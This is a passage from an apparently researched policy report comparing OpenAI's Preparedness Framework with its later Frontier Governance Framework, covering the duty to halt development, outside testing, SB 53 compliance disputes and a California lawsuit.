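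Other laws could fill some of the gaps. Illinois will add audit duties from 2028 under SB 315, one of the state laws that OpenAI has proposed putting into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee. The committee would make someone responsible for safety, but its members would still be company directors, and without a trigger they could approve any release.

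### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" and narrower version of the Preparedness Framework. The comparison matters because California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework. OpenAI (2026), however, wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new framework applies the relevant parts.

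| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
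| Development of the most dangerous models | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No express duty to halt |
| Release | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers major new agents, and requires safeguards during development at the Critical level | Covers them in some cases, for risks from evading oversight |
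| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek it |

The texts support the critics' most important point. The older framework includes an instruction to "halt further development" at the Critical level, and the new one does not. Its closest sentence allows continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable. A lawyer could argue that this sentence forbids development when the risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI did not write that. The new framework also covers fewer of the models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

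The critics overstate the difference in other respects. The new framework covers more kinds of risk and much smaller disasters, so "narrower" describes its duties better than its scope. The older promise of outside testing is also weak, because OpenAI decides when a release warrants it. Even the duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified its own safeguards.

The Midas Project has already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without publishing the risk tiers, from one to three, that the new framework describes. Forlini reports that OpenAI is "confident" it complies. OpenAI has a partial defence, since in the framework it promises to publish "details" of its risk assessments but never expressly promises to publish each tier, and the framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. The highest tier for hacking repeats the older framework's Critical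 threshold almost word for word, so the public already knew roughly how much hacking risk Astra posed. The allegation is stronger on loss of control, which the older framework doesn't assess as a separate category.

OpenAI had ordinary legal reasons to write a separate document, because California and the European Union define risks and covered models in their own ways. No public evidence shows that it left out the duty to halt in order to avoid fines. But a law that penalizes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, and to keep their more ambitious commitments in a document that the law doesn't cover. OpenAI can also revise the new framework on its own. It must publish its reasons for a material change within 30 days and present the change to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, but the text doesn't require the committee's approval.

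A legislature could prevent this by writing the minimum duties into the statute, including when a developer must halt. A company could do the same in its certificate, with a lock like the specimen's.

An ambitious promise can create legal risk even if no one can enforce it directly. Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim depends on OpenAI's mission. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, a much greater threat than SB 53's fines. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem in its models, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and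 published detailed reports since the attack.
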